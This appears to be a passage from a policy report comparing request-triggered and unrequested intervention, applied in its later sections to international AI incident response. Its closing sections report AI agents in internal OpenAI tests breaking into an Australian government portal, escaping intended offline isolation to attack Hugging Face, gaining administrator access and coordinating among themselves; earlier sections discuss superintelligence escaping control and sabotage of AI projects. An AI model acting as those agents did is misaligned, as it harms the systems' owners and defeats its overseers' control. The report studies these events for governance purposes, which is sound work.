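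The convention entered into force in 1975, and a 1973 protocol extended the right to intervene to other dangerous substances from 1983, according to IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*. States probably found this right easier to accept than Article 4(h) because a coastal state that acts against a foreign tanker is protecting its own coast and threatens no government. The risk to its coast also makes it likely to act, so *d* should be higher than for distant presidents asked to send soldiers.

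A coastal state can still choose badly. In November 2002 Spain ordered the Prestige, a leaking tanker registered in the Bahamas, away from its coast instead of giving it shelter. The ship broke up six days later, and its oil polluted long stretches of the Spanish and French coasts. Many salvage experts thought a sheltered bay would have contained the spill. Spain had reason to fear damage to whichever bay it chose, but sending the ship away spread the oil over a far larger area.

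### Federations with both triggers

Some federations require a request for ordinary emergencies and drop the requirement for particular dangers.

| Rule | With a request | Without a request | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 35, German Basic Law | A state asks for outside police, soldiers or other help after a natural disaster or grave accident | The federal government acts if the danger threatens more than one state | The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, at any time |
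| Guarantee Clause, US Constitution | A state's legislature, or its governor if the legislature cannot meet, asks for protection against domestic violence | The federal government must protect the states against invasion | The clause names nobody |
| US Insurrection Act | A state's legislature, or its governor if the legislature cannot meet, asks for help against an insurrection | The president finds that unrest blocks the enforcement of federal law, or that a state is failing to protect constitutional rights | Congress by passing a law, and courts to a disputed extent |

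The German rule is the easiest to apply because its condition is largely geographical. If a river floods only one state, that state's government decides whether to ask for help. If the flood also threatens a second state downstream, the federal government may send the army or tell other states to supply police without waiting for a request, because the first state's reluctance to ask could harm others. It may do so only as far as an effective response requires.

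Germany's Constitutional Court further limited this power in 2012, when it allowed the armed forces to use military weapons under Article 35 only in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. In 2013 it held that the whole cabinet must decide on a deployment in a disaster affecting several states, even when time is short. This makes it harder for one minister to misuse the power, but it could delay the response to a hijacked aircraft by critical minutes.

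In the United States, even a governor who wants federal troops can lose time over how to request them. During the Detroit riot of July 1967, in which 43 people died, Governor George Romney and federal officials argued over whether he had to state formally that he could not control the situation. Paratroopers entered the streets about a day after Romney first raised the subject of federal troops.

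The best American case for acting without a request is Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, where the governor would never have asked for help because he was the one breaking the law. Governor Orval Faubus used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. President Dwight Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent in paratroopers.

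The disputes of 2025 and 2026 concern the opposite danger, that a president claims an emergency the state denies. In June 2025 President Donald Trump took control of California's National Guard over the governor's objection and sent it to Los Angeles, followed by Marines. In October he took control of the Illinois Guard against Governor JB Pritzker's wishes, according to GBH (2025). He relied on a law that lets a president call up the Guard if he is unable to execute federal law "with the regular forces", rather than on the better-known Insurrection Act.

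On 2 September a federal judge ruled that using troops for civilian law enforcement in Los Angeles was illegal, although an appeal court temporarily paused that ruling, according to States United's *Backgrounder*. Another judge blocked the Chicago deployment on 9 October, and a unanimous appeal panel agreed that the facts did not justify the deployment. About 200 soldiers whom the governor of Texas had sent to help waited for weeks and went home in November.

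The Supreme Court voted six to three on 23 December to leave in place the block on deploying the National Guard in Chicago. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025) explains that the majority thought the law probably does not allow the Guard to go where the president could not lawfully send regular troops. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Chicago over Trump in dispute over Guard* (2025), Justice Samuel Alito objected that the Court had no basis for rejecting the president's finding that civilian officers could not enforce immigration law. On 31 December an appeals court returned control of California's Guard to the state.

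Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted with the majority but warned that, under its reasoning, the president could not call up the Guard if a mob attacked a federal courthouse when no regular troops were ready. He also thought presidents might use regular soldiers more often, according to The Washington Times (2025). The second worry seems more serious because the ruling left the Insurrection Act untouched.

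About a month before the November 2026 elections, Trump said that he had never used the Insurrection Act but could, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Makes Sinister Midterm Threat as Panic Grips GOP*. According to EconoTimes' *Scholar Says Insurrection Act History Narrows Presidential Deference* (2026), the legal scholar Joshua Braver argues that courts should defer broadly to the president under only one of the Act's four triggers. *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord, 2026) goes further and proposes a single new statute with enforceable limits and judicial review.

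Court review can stop a bad deployment within days, but it can also delay a good one, and a riot may end before the appeal is decided. However, if the president alone decides whether the conditions for deployment exist, those conditions restrain only a president who wants to follow them. Germany reduces this problem by using a condition that outsiders can check on a map and by letting the states jointly end the operation.

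### Can advance consent replace a fresh request?

Advance consent is most useful when the affected party has lost the ability to ask. For example, a president locked in his residence by soldiers can't call an ally. If his country had agreed beforehand that its neighbours could reverse a coup, the neighbours would at least know what it wanted when it was free to choose. Such a clause might also deter a coup.

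If a state may withdraw its consent at any time, as the Institut de Droit International and Graham hold, a treaty can supply consent when the state is silent but cannot override a current refusal. Burundi had joined the African Union and agreed to carry out the Peace and Security Council's decisions, as the communiqué of December 2015 reminded it, but its refusal still ended the mission.

Defenders of binding consent reply that this makes the promise worthless just when it matters, because the people who seize power will always withdraw it. That is a good argument if the refusal comes from officers who overthrew the government that signed the treaty, but much less persuasive if it comes from a government that voters have since elected. An intervener would have to decide which kind of government was refusing, and Cyprus illustrates how self-interest can affect that decision.

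Kritsiotis and colleagues suggest that if consent later proves invalid, help an outsider gave in good faith does not automatically become unlawful, but an outsider that knew of the defect is not protected. Applied to an old treaty, this rule would protect a neighbour that intervened quickly after a coup cut all contact, but would do little for one that had already received a clear refusal.

The Panama Canal treaties, which Hafner thought could work without a new request, were tested in December 1989, when the United States invaded Panama and overthrew its ruler, Manuel Noriega. The United States cited protecting the canal as one of several reasons. The UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by 75 votes to 20, with 40 abstentions. The vote suggests that other states will read even a specific clause narrowly, though it doesn't prove that the canal clause was invalid, since removing a government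 goes far beyond defending a waterway.

Advance consent has caused less trouble where it allows entry without combat. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a surprise inspection of another member, which has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that accuses another needs evidence it is willing to defend, and it may fear that the other will demand an inspection in return.

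Ship-boarding agreements offer a compromise. Under a 2004 agreement between the United States and Liberia, an American vessel that suspects a Liberian-flagged ship of carrying weapons of mass destruction asks Liberia for permission to board. If Liberia has acknowledged the request but does not answer within two hours, its silence counts as permission. Liberia can still refuse, so the agreement solves the problem of slow replies but not of refusals. It works partly because the request comes from the outsider, who has already noticed the danger.

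### Do peacekeepers need consent to succeed?

The comparison so far has assumed that help works equally well with and without a request. The best evidence on this comes from peacekeeping. Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) compares how long peace lasted after more than 90 ceasefires in civil wars from 1989 to 1999, some with peacekeepers and some without. Because peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases, she adjusted for conditions that make war more likely to return.

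On her conservative estimate, peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. She also found that small, lightly armed missions that relied on the parties' consent were often as effective as the larger enforcement missions, which the Security Council had authorised under Chapter VII of the UN Charter to use force beyond self-defence. Her interviews with former fighters and officials in Mozambique, Sierra Leone and Bangladesh suggest this was because peacekeepers helped mainly by reassuring each side about the other, settling small incidents and making peace more rewarding, and guns added little to that work.

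In a study published the same year, Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti compared similar conflicts with and without UN missions. They found that missions helped peace last after a war but found no effect on ending wars still under way. This fits the idea that peacekeepers need some willingness from the parties.

Later research is more favourable to strong forces. In *Beyond Keeping Peace*, Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2014) examined monthly data on civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa from 1992 to 2011. They found fewer battle deaths when more UN troops were deployed, but no clear difference with more police or observers. Håvard Hegre, Hultman and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2019) simulated different UN policies for 2001 to 2013 and estimated that well-funded missions with strong mandates could have reduced major armed conflict by up to two thirds compared with no missions.

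These results conflict with Fortna's less than they seem to, because she studied whether peace lasted after a ceasefire, while Hultman and her colleagues counted deaths during the fighting. In the 2019 simulation, a strong mandate could also mean a broad civilian programme, not just permission to use force.

A bigger problem is that a Chapter VII mandate doesn't reliably show that the host government withheld consent. The mandate permits troops to use force, but most governments hosting such missions had agreed to their presence. Since 1999 the Security Council has given nearly all its large new missions this authority, so recent data are even less useful for studying entry without consent. These missions still depend heavily on the host. The UN force in Mali had a Chapter VII mandate, but when the military government told it to leave in June 2023, the Council ended the mission, and the force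 was out by the end of the year.

The studies therefore give good evidence that outside forces can help, and fair evidence that consent-based missions do about as well as ones with more power to fight. They can't show how well a force would have done in Burundi against the government's will, because such operations are too rare and outsiders choose them for reasons related to their chances of success. Most of the peacekeepers also arrived after months of preparation, so the results may not carry over to an emergency that lasts a few days.

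### Adding resistance and mistakes to the calculation

Help probably works less well when the affected party resists it, since that party has the keys, the maps and the local staff. We can adjust the invented numbers given at the beginning to reflect this.

| Rule | Calculation | Incidents with effective help |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 28% |
| Request only, but the affected party asks in 75% of the incidents it notices | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 | 42% |
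| Outsiders decide, act in 60% of incidents, and help equally well | 0.6 × 0.7 | 42% |
| Outsiders decide, act in 60% of incidents, but resistance lowers effectiveness to 40% | 0.6 × 0.4 | 24% |
| Request first; outsiders act in 30% of the remaining incidents, at 40% effectiveness | 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 35% |

Getting the affected party to ask more often can do as much good as letting outsiders decide when to act, and it creates no new power to misuse. Outsiders who act in 60 percent of real incidents will also sometimes act on false alarms or pretexts. If help is equally effective either way, they rescue 14 more victims per 100 incidents than they would if they had to wait for a request. Fourteen wrongful interventions would cancel that gain if each did as much harm as a rescue does good, and seven would cancel it if each did twice as much harm. A single wrongful intervention can last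 for decades, as in Cyprus.

The mixed rule in the last row keeps every request that would have come anyway, provided the affected party doesn't change its behavior. But it may do so once it knows that outsiders can override it. If it hides incidents, and the share in which it asks in time falls from 40 to 30 percent, the mixed rule works in about 29 percent of incidents (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4), hardly better than the request rule alone. If it asks sooner to keep control of the response, and the share rises to 50 percent, the mixed rule works in 41 percent (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4). In this example, the mixed rule's effect on the affected party's willingness to ask can matter as much as the help that outsiders give without a request.

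## What has been proposed for AI incidents?

No request-triggered agreement made specifically for AI incidents appears to be in force. A government that wants help with an AI incident has to use arrangements made for other emergencies, such as the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, or ask a friendly government or the company whose system is involved. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for exchanging information about AI incidents, but it includes no promise of help. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, is also about notification and requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state.

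Most of the other ideas have not been put into practice. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) offers criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. Scientists who met in Venice in 2024 want governments to agree on emergency plans beforehand. Several proposals would have the United Nations coordinate a response or send technical help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025) would let states stop a dangerous AI project by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to sabotage such projects without any agreement.

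| What outsiders would do | Proposal | Who or what triggers it | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | US-China incident channel | Either government, if it chooses to call | Agreed, but not publicly confirmed to be working |
| Notify | SB 53 | An incident that fits the law's definition | In force |
| Notify and prepare | Venice statement | Warning signs that governments agree on beforehand | Statement by scientists |
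| Assist | Framework by Gomez and colleagues | An assessment against eight criteria | Research proposal |
| Assist | UN Emergency Platform, as first proposed | The UN Secretary-General | Governments did not grant him the power |
| Intervene | Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Any member state with credible evidence of a violation | Draft text |
| Intervene | Deterrence by sabotage | A rival state | Strategy paper; its authors think the threat already exists |

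### The US-China incident channel

Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes the channel in one sentence. The White House's version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly the same but uses the term "SI incidents" because Trump prefers "super intelligence". Neither sentence defines an incident, names the offices that would take a call, or requires anyone to call.

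A channel could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not deliberate. A prompt call with technical details would help, but the government receiving it would still need a reason to believe the caller.

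The existing lines between the United States and China are poorly suited to AI incidents. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the telephone link between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military plane collided near Hainan in 2001. The people answering would also need to understand AI well enough to judge what the caller was describing.

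Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, outlined a better channel after the US and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May. It would be voluntary and carry only technical information. Civilian agencies would run it, because military contacts are often disrupted first when relations worsen. The US State Department could lead on the American side, supported by the government centre that tests models with the leading AI companies. The Chinese foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator. The two sides would also use the channel for routine exchanges, so that both would have experience with it before an emergency.

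The proposed definition of an incident covers sudden events in which a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes gradual problems and clearly hostile acts attributed to a state. The second exclusion could be hard to apply, since a government that has just discovered an intrusion often doesn't know who is responsible. But because the exclusion covers only "clearly" hostile acts, the government could still ask for help before attribution is settled.

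One objection is that China could demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh answer that neither side has much leverage if both think they benefit, and they see some signs that both do. Xi has called technological loss of control a risk, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In the United States, Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model appears to have pushed the Trump administration towards more oversight.

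Another objection is that both governments still have weak systems for learning about incidents at home. Karson and Koh reply that a channel takes time to set up, so waiting for perfect reporting could take too long. That seems right, but a government can't share information about incidents it doesn't know about. The unanswered hotline calls are a harder problem, because the silence was probably a political choice, and a government could also tell a civilian office not to answer. Karson and Koh accept that no channel between the two countries is immune to political shocks.

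On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent outlined plans for a direct channel to report serious incidents, but VOA noted that he did not say whether it was operational. After Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, 2026). No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

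The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report from the same day, said the two sides were expected to settle the channel's details in the following days. Neither government appears to have since announced who will answer calls or what counts as an incident.

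Even a working channel would not be a request-triggered agreement, because a caller could warn, explain or ask a question without the other side having to do anything in response. A government could use the line to ask for help, and Karson and Koh leave room for closer coordination later. But it is hard to imagine China inviting American engineers into a damaged data centre, or the reverse. Trump also told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A duty to seek or accept foreign help would probably conflict with that position, though a voluntary telephone line does not.

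### Which incidents need an international response?

The US-China agreement apparently leaves each government to decide what is worth a call. Gomez and colleagues, most of them from a research programme called the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, tried to write rules for that decision. They collected 27 factors used in existing rules for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents, bank computer failures and AI, and reduced them to eight criteria.

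| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did an AI system help cause the incident, and how certain is that? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military AI? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones, so that they should count together? |
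| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing the incident require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? |

*Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who obtains them can copy and run it. If an incident meets criterion 3, the outcome is "escalate", meaning it requires international coordination, even if nobody has been hurt yet. The same applies if the harm is severe and several countries must work together to contain it. An incident that falls short of this but reveals a wider risk or matters across borders is an "alert", which warrants capacity support or information sharing. All other incidents are marked "discard"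 and get no international response.

Capacity support is the closest the framework comes to assistance, but none of its eight criteria is a request from the affected party. A country's lack of capacity is only one reason that containing an incident may require international coordination. Suppose an AI system wrecks hospital computers in a small country, and the government stops it from spreading but can't restore the records. The incident might not qualify for an alert, although the country badly needs help. A simple fix would be to treat a government's request as sufficient for an alert. Some governments would probably ask too often, but an alert need only oblige others to consider the request, much as the nuclear assistance convention does.

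Gomez and Machado (2026) have good reason not to rely on requests alone, because the affected party may be the last to know about an incident. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, they argue for acting before anyone has confirmed harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the danger and the damage. For example, a company might notice that someone has copied its model's weights but not know what the thief then does with them. They explain that waiting for proof of harm could mean missing the chance to intervene.

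Under current laws, an event often counts as a reportable incident only after it causes harm. Under SB 53, a leak of model weights becomes a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The serious incidents that companies must report under the EU's AI Act also mostly require harm to have occurred. Gomez and colleagues also argue for mandatory reporting on the grounds that AI developers are usually the first to see a danger and have the least reason to report it. A reporting duty would also help an agreement that activates on request, provided the authority that receives the report warns the victim in time for it to ask.

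### Ten incidents as a test

Gomez and colleagues then applied their criteria to ten incidents and asked at which point, if any, each would have triggered a response. Five came out as "escalate":

- a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for cyber-espionage in several countries;
- sexualised images of real people, including minors, that users made with xAI's Grok at up to about 6,700 an hour;
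- signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking among about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users;
- influence campaigns using AI-written news that Russian military intelligence funded;
- a network of more than 280 websites that planted Russian propaganda in the material from which AI models learn.

Two incidents led to an alert. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer who had rejected its work.

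The assessors discarded the remaining three. Indian authorities had stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Israel's use of AI to choose military targets fell outside the scope. OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, but the assessors did not consider AI a cause of the attack.

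The exercise was better at finding gaps than at showing that the criteria work. Its designers also decided which classifications were correct, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. The two cases of Russian influence overlap because both include the same entry from a public incident database. The Grok and ChatGPT cases are less clear than their classification suggests. Neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions, and the team classified them as "escalate" only after counting many small harms together.

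Counting harms together could be useful, since a million degrading images are worse than one. But when the harm never stops, the alarm would always be on, and governments would learn nothing from it. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the normal level of such harm and escalating only when it rises sharply, much as banks do with fraud. Emergency help is also poorly suited to ongoing harm, because there is no particular day on which a government would ask for it.

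### Who would send the help?

Proposals for assistance are less developed. Chatham House, a London think tank, has suggested preparing crisis tools in advance so that governments don't have to invent them during an emergency. Other proposals would build an emergency system around the United Nations and offer technical help to states that lack their own experts. These ideas most closely resemble the nuclear assistance convention.

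In December 2023, an interim report by the UN's advisory body on AI listed coordinating emergency responses among the tasks that international institutions might take on. The body's final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel, regular talks and a fund to help poorer countries build capacity, but no emergency service. The UN has since created the panel and the talks, but neither has specialists to send to a government that asks for help.

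A UN system would also struggle to find the right helpers. If an AI agent damaged a country's electricity network, the government would need engineers to restore the power, who could come from a neighbouring country or from a pool like the EU's. It might also need the company running the agent to shut it down and hand over records of its actions. A state with a radiation accident can turn to many other states for doctors, but a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, control the most capable AI models. The country asking for help could therefore depend on the company that caused the incident, or on that company's government.

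This is a reason to ask through an international body, which could pass on the request and check the company's account of events. The company would have to agree beforehand to answer, since it may otherwise consult its lawyers first. Governments could require this promise as a condition of selling AI services in their country. A small country would have little power to insist on this alone, but a regional group might have enough.

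Another way to save time is to agree in advance on what everyone will do. In September 2024, after a meeting in Venice, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together prominent Chinese and Western scientists, called for *emergency preparedness agreements*. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Each country would have an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. These authorities would work together on a global contingency plan and commit to registering advanced models, reporting incidents and setting *tripwires*, which are warning signs in a model that call for action.

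The scientists' main reason was that catastrophic risks from AI could arrive at any time, and governments can't negotiate a response from scratch in a few hours. One objection is that a tripwire is only as reliable as its test, and a company or government that wants to continue will dispute the result. Supporters can reply that it is still easier to argue about a test before anyone has failed it. The statement suggests enforcing the rules through incentives, such as making market access depend on compliance. Most of these measures would take effect without a new request, but they fall well short of letting one country enter another's data centres.

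### Who may declare an emergency?

The fate of the UN Emergency Platform suggests how governments would react to a global emergency arrangement that somebody else could activate. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the platform in 2021 and set out the details in March 2023. In a crisis that hit many countries and several parts of the economy at once, the Secretary-General would bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and others for a limited period to coordinate a response, without creating a new organisation. Guterres's examples included pandemics and major disruptions in cyberspace, so a large AI incident could have qualified.

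Guterres wanted the General Assembly to give him standing authority to convene the platform automatically when a crisis was serious enough. He would first consult the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council and the relevant governments, but the decision would be his. Supporters pointed to the slow and fragmented response to Covid-19. If 193 governments must first agree that there is an emergency, the platform may well meet after the worst is over.

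Some governments objected that the platform would give the Secretary-General too much power, duplicate the work of existing bodies and threaten national sovereignty. The main reply was that the platform could only bring people together. It would have had no authority to send anyone into a country or spend a government's money. The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024, did not include the standing authority. Members instead asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to improve the UN's response within existing authorities and in consultation with them.

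If governments would not let the Secretary-General convene a crisis body on his own judgement, they are even less likely to let the UN send AI experts uninvited. Requiring a request would avoid this dispute because each government would decide only for itself. But this could fail in a crisis affecting dozens of countries, because each might wait for another to ask first. The UN would also still need someone with the power to decide who gets the few available experts. An agreement could let any affected state activate the system while letting each country accept or refuse help on its own territory, which would preserve most of what the objectors wanted to protect.

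### Stopping an AI project without being asked

A request does little to stop a government or company that is causing the danger and wants to continue. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement with this case in mind. They fear that *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would escape human control and could kill everyone. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a group of states that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Any cluster of computers more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be registered so that inspectors could monitor it.

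If there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence anyway, a member state could take *protective actions*, even against a country that never joined. These range from cyberattacks to the destruction of AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, used only after measures such as sanctions unless there is no time to try those first. The state may not use them as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government, and it must explain publicly what it did.

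The argument for this is that if a project in one country could kill people everywhere, all of them are affected parties, so it makes no sense to wait for the host government to ask. The draft also sets tighter limits than the treaty that Turkey invoked in Cyprus in 1974.

Many people reject the premise, though, or doubt that anyone could tell that superintelligence was close. The draft's main weakness is that the state wanting to attack would also judge the evidence. It might make an honest mistake or see a chance to cripple a competitor's industry. Countries outside the agreement would not have consented, and the claim that bombing a data centre is self-defence would be fiercely disputed, because the system that supposedly threatens the attacker doesn't exist yet. Supporters can reply that registration and inspections would give members shared evidence, and that without agreed rules, rivals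 might attack each other in a panic. This reply has some force among members, but it does much less to justify attacking a country that refused to join.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to intervene even without a treaty. They argue that a state close to superintelligence might soon be able to dominate its rivals or might lose control of the system, so the rivals would spy on the project and then sabotage it covertly to prevent either outcome. If that failed, they could attack openly with cyber weapons or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The three call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already roughly describes the position of the major powers. Because every state would know that its rivals could stop a reckless project, none would have much reason to start one.

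To make this less dangerous, they recommend that states tell each other which steps they would take and in what order, and build large data centres away from cities. Critics doubt that the threat is clear enough to deter anyone. A nuclear missile launch is easy to recognise, but nobody knows which training run would lead to superintelligence, and a company could spread the work over many sites. Sabotage might only delay it, while a strike on a nuclear power's territory could start a war. Defenders answer that deterrence has never required certainty and that a state could begin with mild sabotage and stop if the other side backed down. This gradual approach makes an immediate catastrophe less likely, but each government would still have to guess how the other would interpret each step.

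Covert sabotage could also undermine the US-China incident channel. If each government expects the other to damage its AI systems secretly, a real malfunction will look like an attack, and a call denying responsibility will be hard to believe. A government that did cause the damage would have good reason not to answer the other's call.

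## Would a request trigger work in an AI incident?

In two well-documented AI incidents of 2026, the victims could not have asked OpenAI to stop the intrusions because they didn't know its software was responsible. Both intrusions came from *AI agents*, programs that use an AI model to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was running the agents in internal tests. In June, one of them got into an Australian government website, and in July, hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

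| Step | Australian Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11–13 July |
| Victim notices | After OpenAI's email of 10 September | By 13 July, when it cuts off the agents' access |
| Victim brings in help | 15 September: the national cyber agency | By 16 July: forensic specialists and the police |
| OpenAI finds out that its agents did it | By 12 August | 20 July |

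### Could Australia have asked sooner?

The agent was researching public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it first failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into another agency's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

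OpenAI emailed the victim just under 83 days after the break-in. The usual count of 84 days uses the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and at least another 29 to tell the victim.

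OpenAI attributes the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but the company could have sent a provisional warning in the meantime. It also sent the email to a poor address. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, this was a mailbox where the public reports security flaws, which attracts hoaxes and which staff checked once a day.

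Services Australia, which runs the portal, saw the email about 35 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, informed the national cyber agency (the Australian Signals Directorate), and took the portal offline that evening, more than five and a half days after the email arrived. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September, after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told the institute.

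In principle, the government could have asked for help in June. It only had to notice something odd on the server to call its own cyber agency, even without knowing that the intruder was an AI agent or whose agent it was. The agent was blocked repeatedly before it got through, but public websites block unwanted traffic every day, and this one held little of value, so staff had no strong reason to look closely. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

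Realistically, Australia could ask for help only after OpenAI had told it about the breach. If OpenAI had sent its email on 13 August and Services Australia had responded at the same pace, the portal would have gone offline on 18 August, four weeks earlier than it did but still two months after the break-in.

The delay probably did little damage. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had kept its access. But this was partly luck, because the flaw stayed open all summer and anyone else could have used it.

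### Who asked whom for help over Hugging Face?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data happened in the early hours of Saturday 11 July, and the last large theft happened about 44 hours later.

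Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company reported that it had brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. It had worked out that an AI system was behind the attack but did not know which model.

Hugging Face had also tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The providers' safety filters blocked the material because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own machines, using a model that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Its request for help failed at the third step of the activation chain, the answer, because the helper could not verify who was asking. AI companies could prevent this by registering trusted incident responders in advance.

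OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. It did not know that its agents were responsible for the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to start shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The companies realised that they were investigating the same attack, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

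They might have made the connection on 17 July if they had compared technical evidence, assuming Hugging Face had found the server name by then. That would have been too late to stop the theft, but before agents took control of part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure on 19 July.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal software store. The responders took the store offline, rebuilt it and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. The people leading the response had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another.

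### The terms for METR and Redwood Research

After the attack, OpenAI invited researchers from two nonprofits: METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They reached an agreement on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI traced the attack. The arrangement was itself a small request-triggered agreement with a narrow scope of consent.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the terms. Three researchers could work on OpenAI's premises and answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded how far the break-in had gone, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They could describe the general terms of their engagement,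 but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report.

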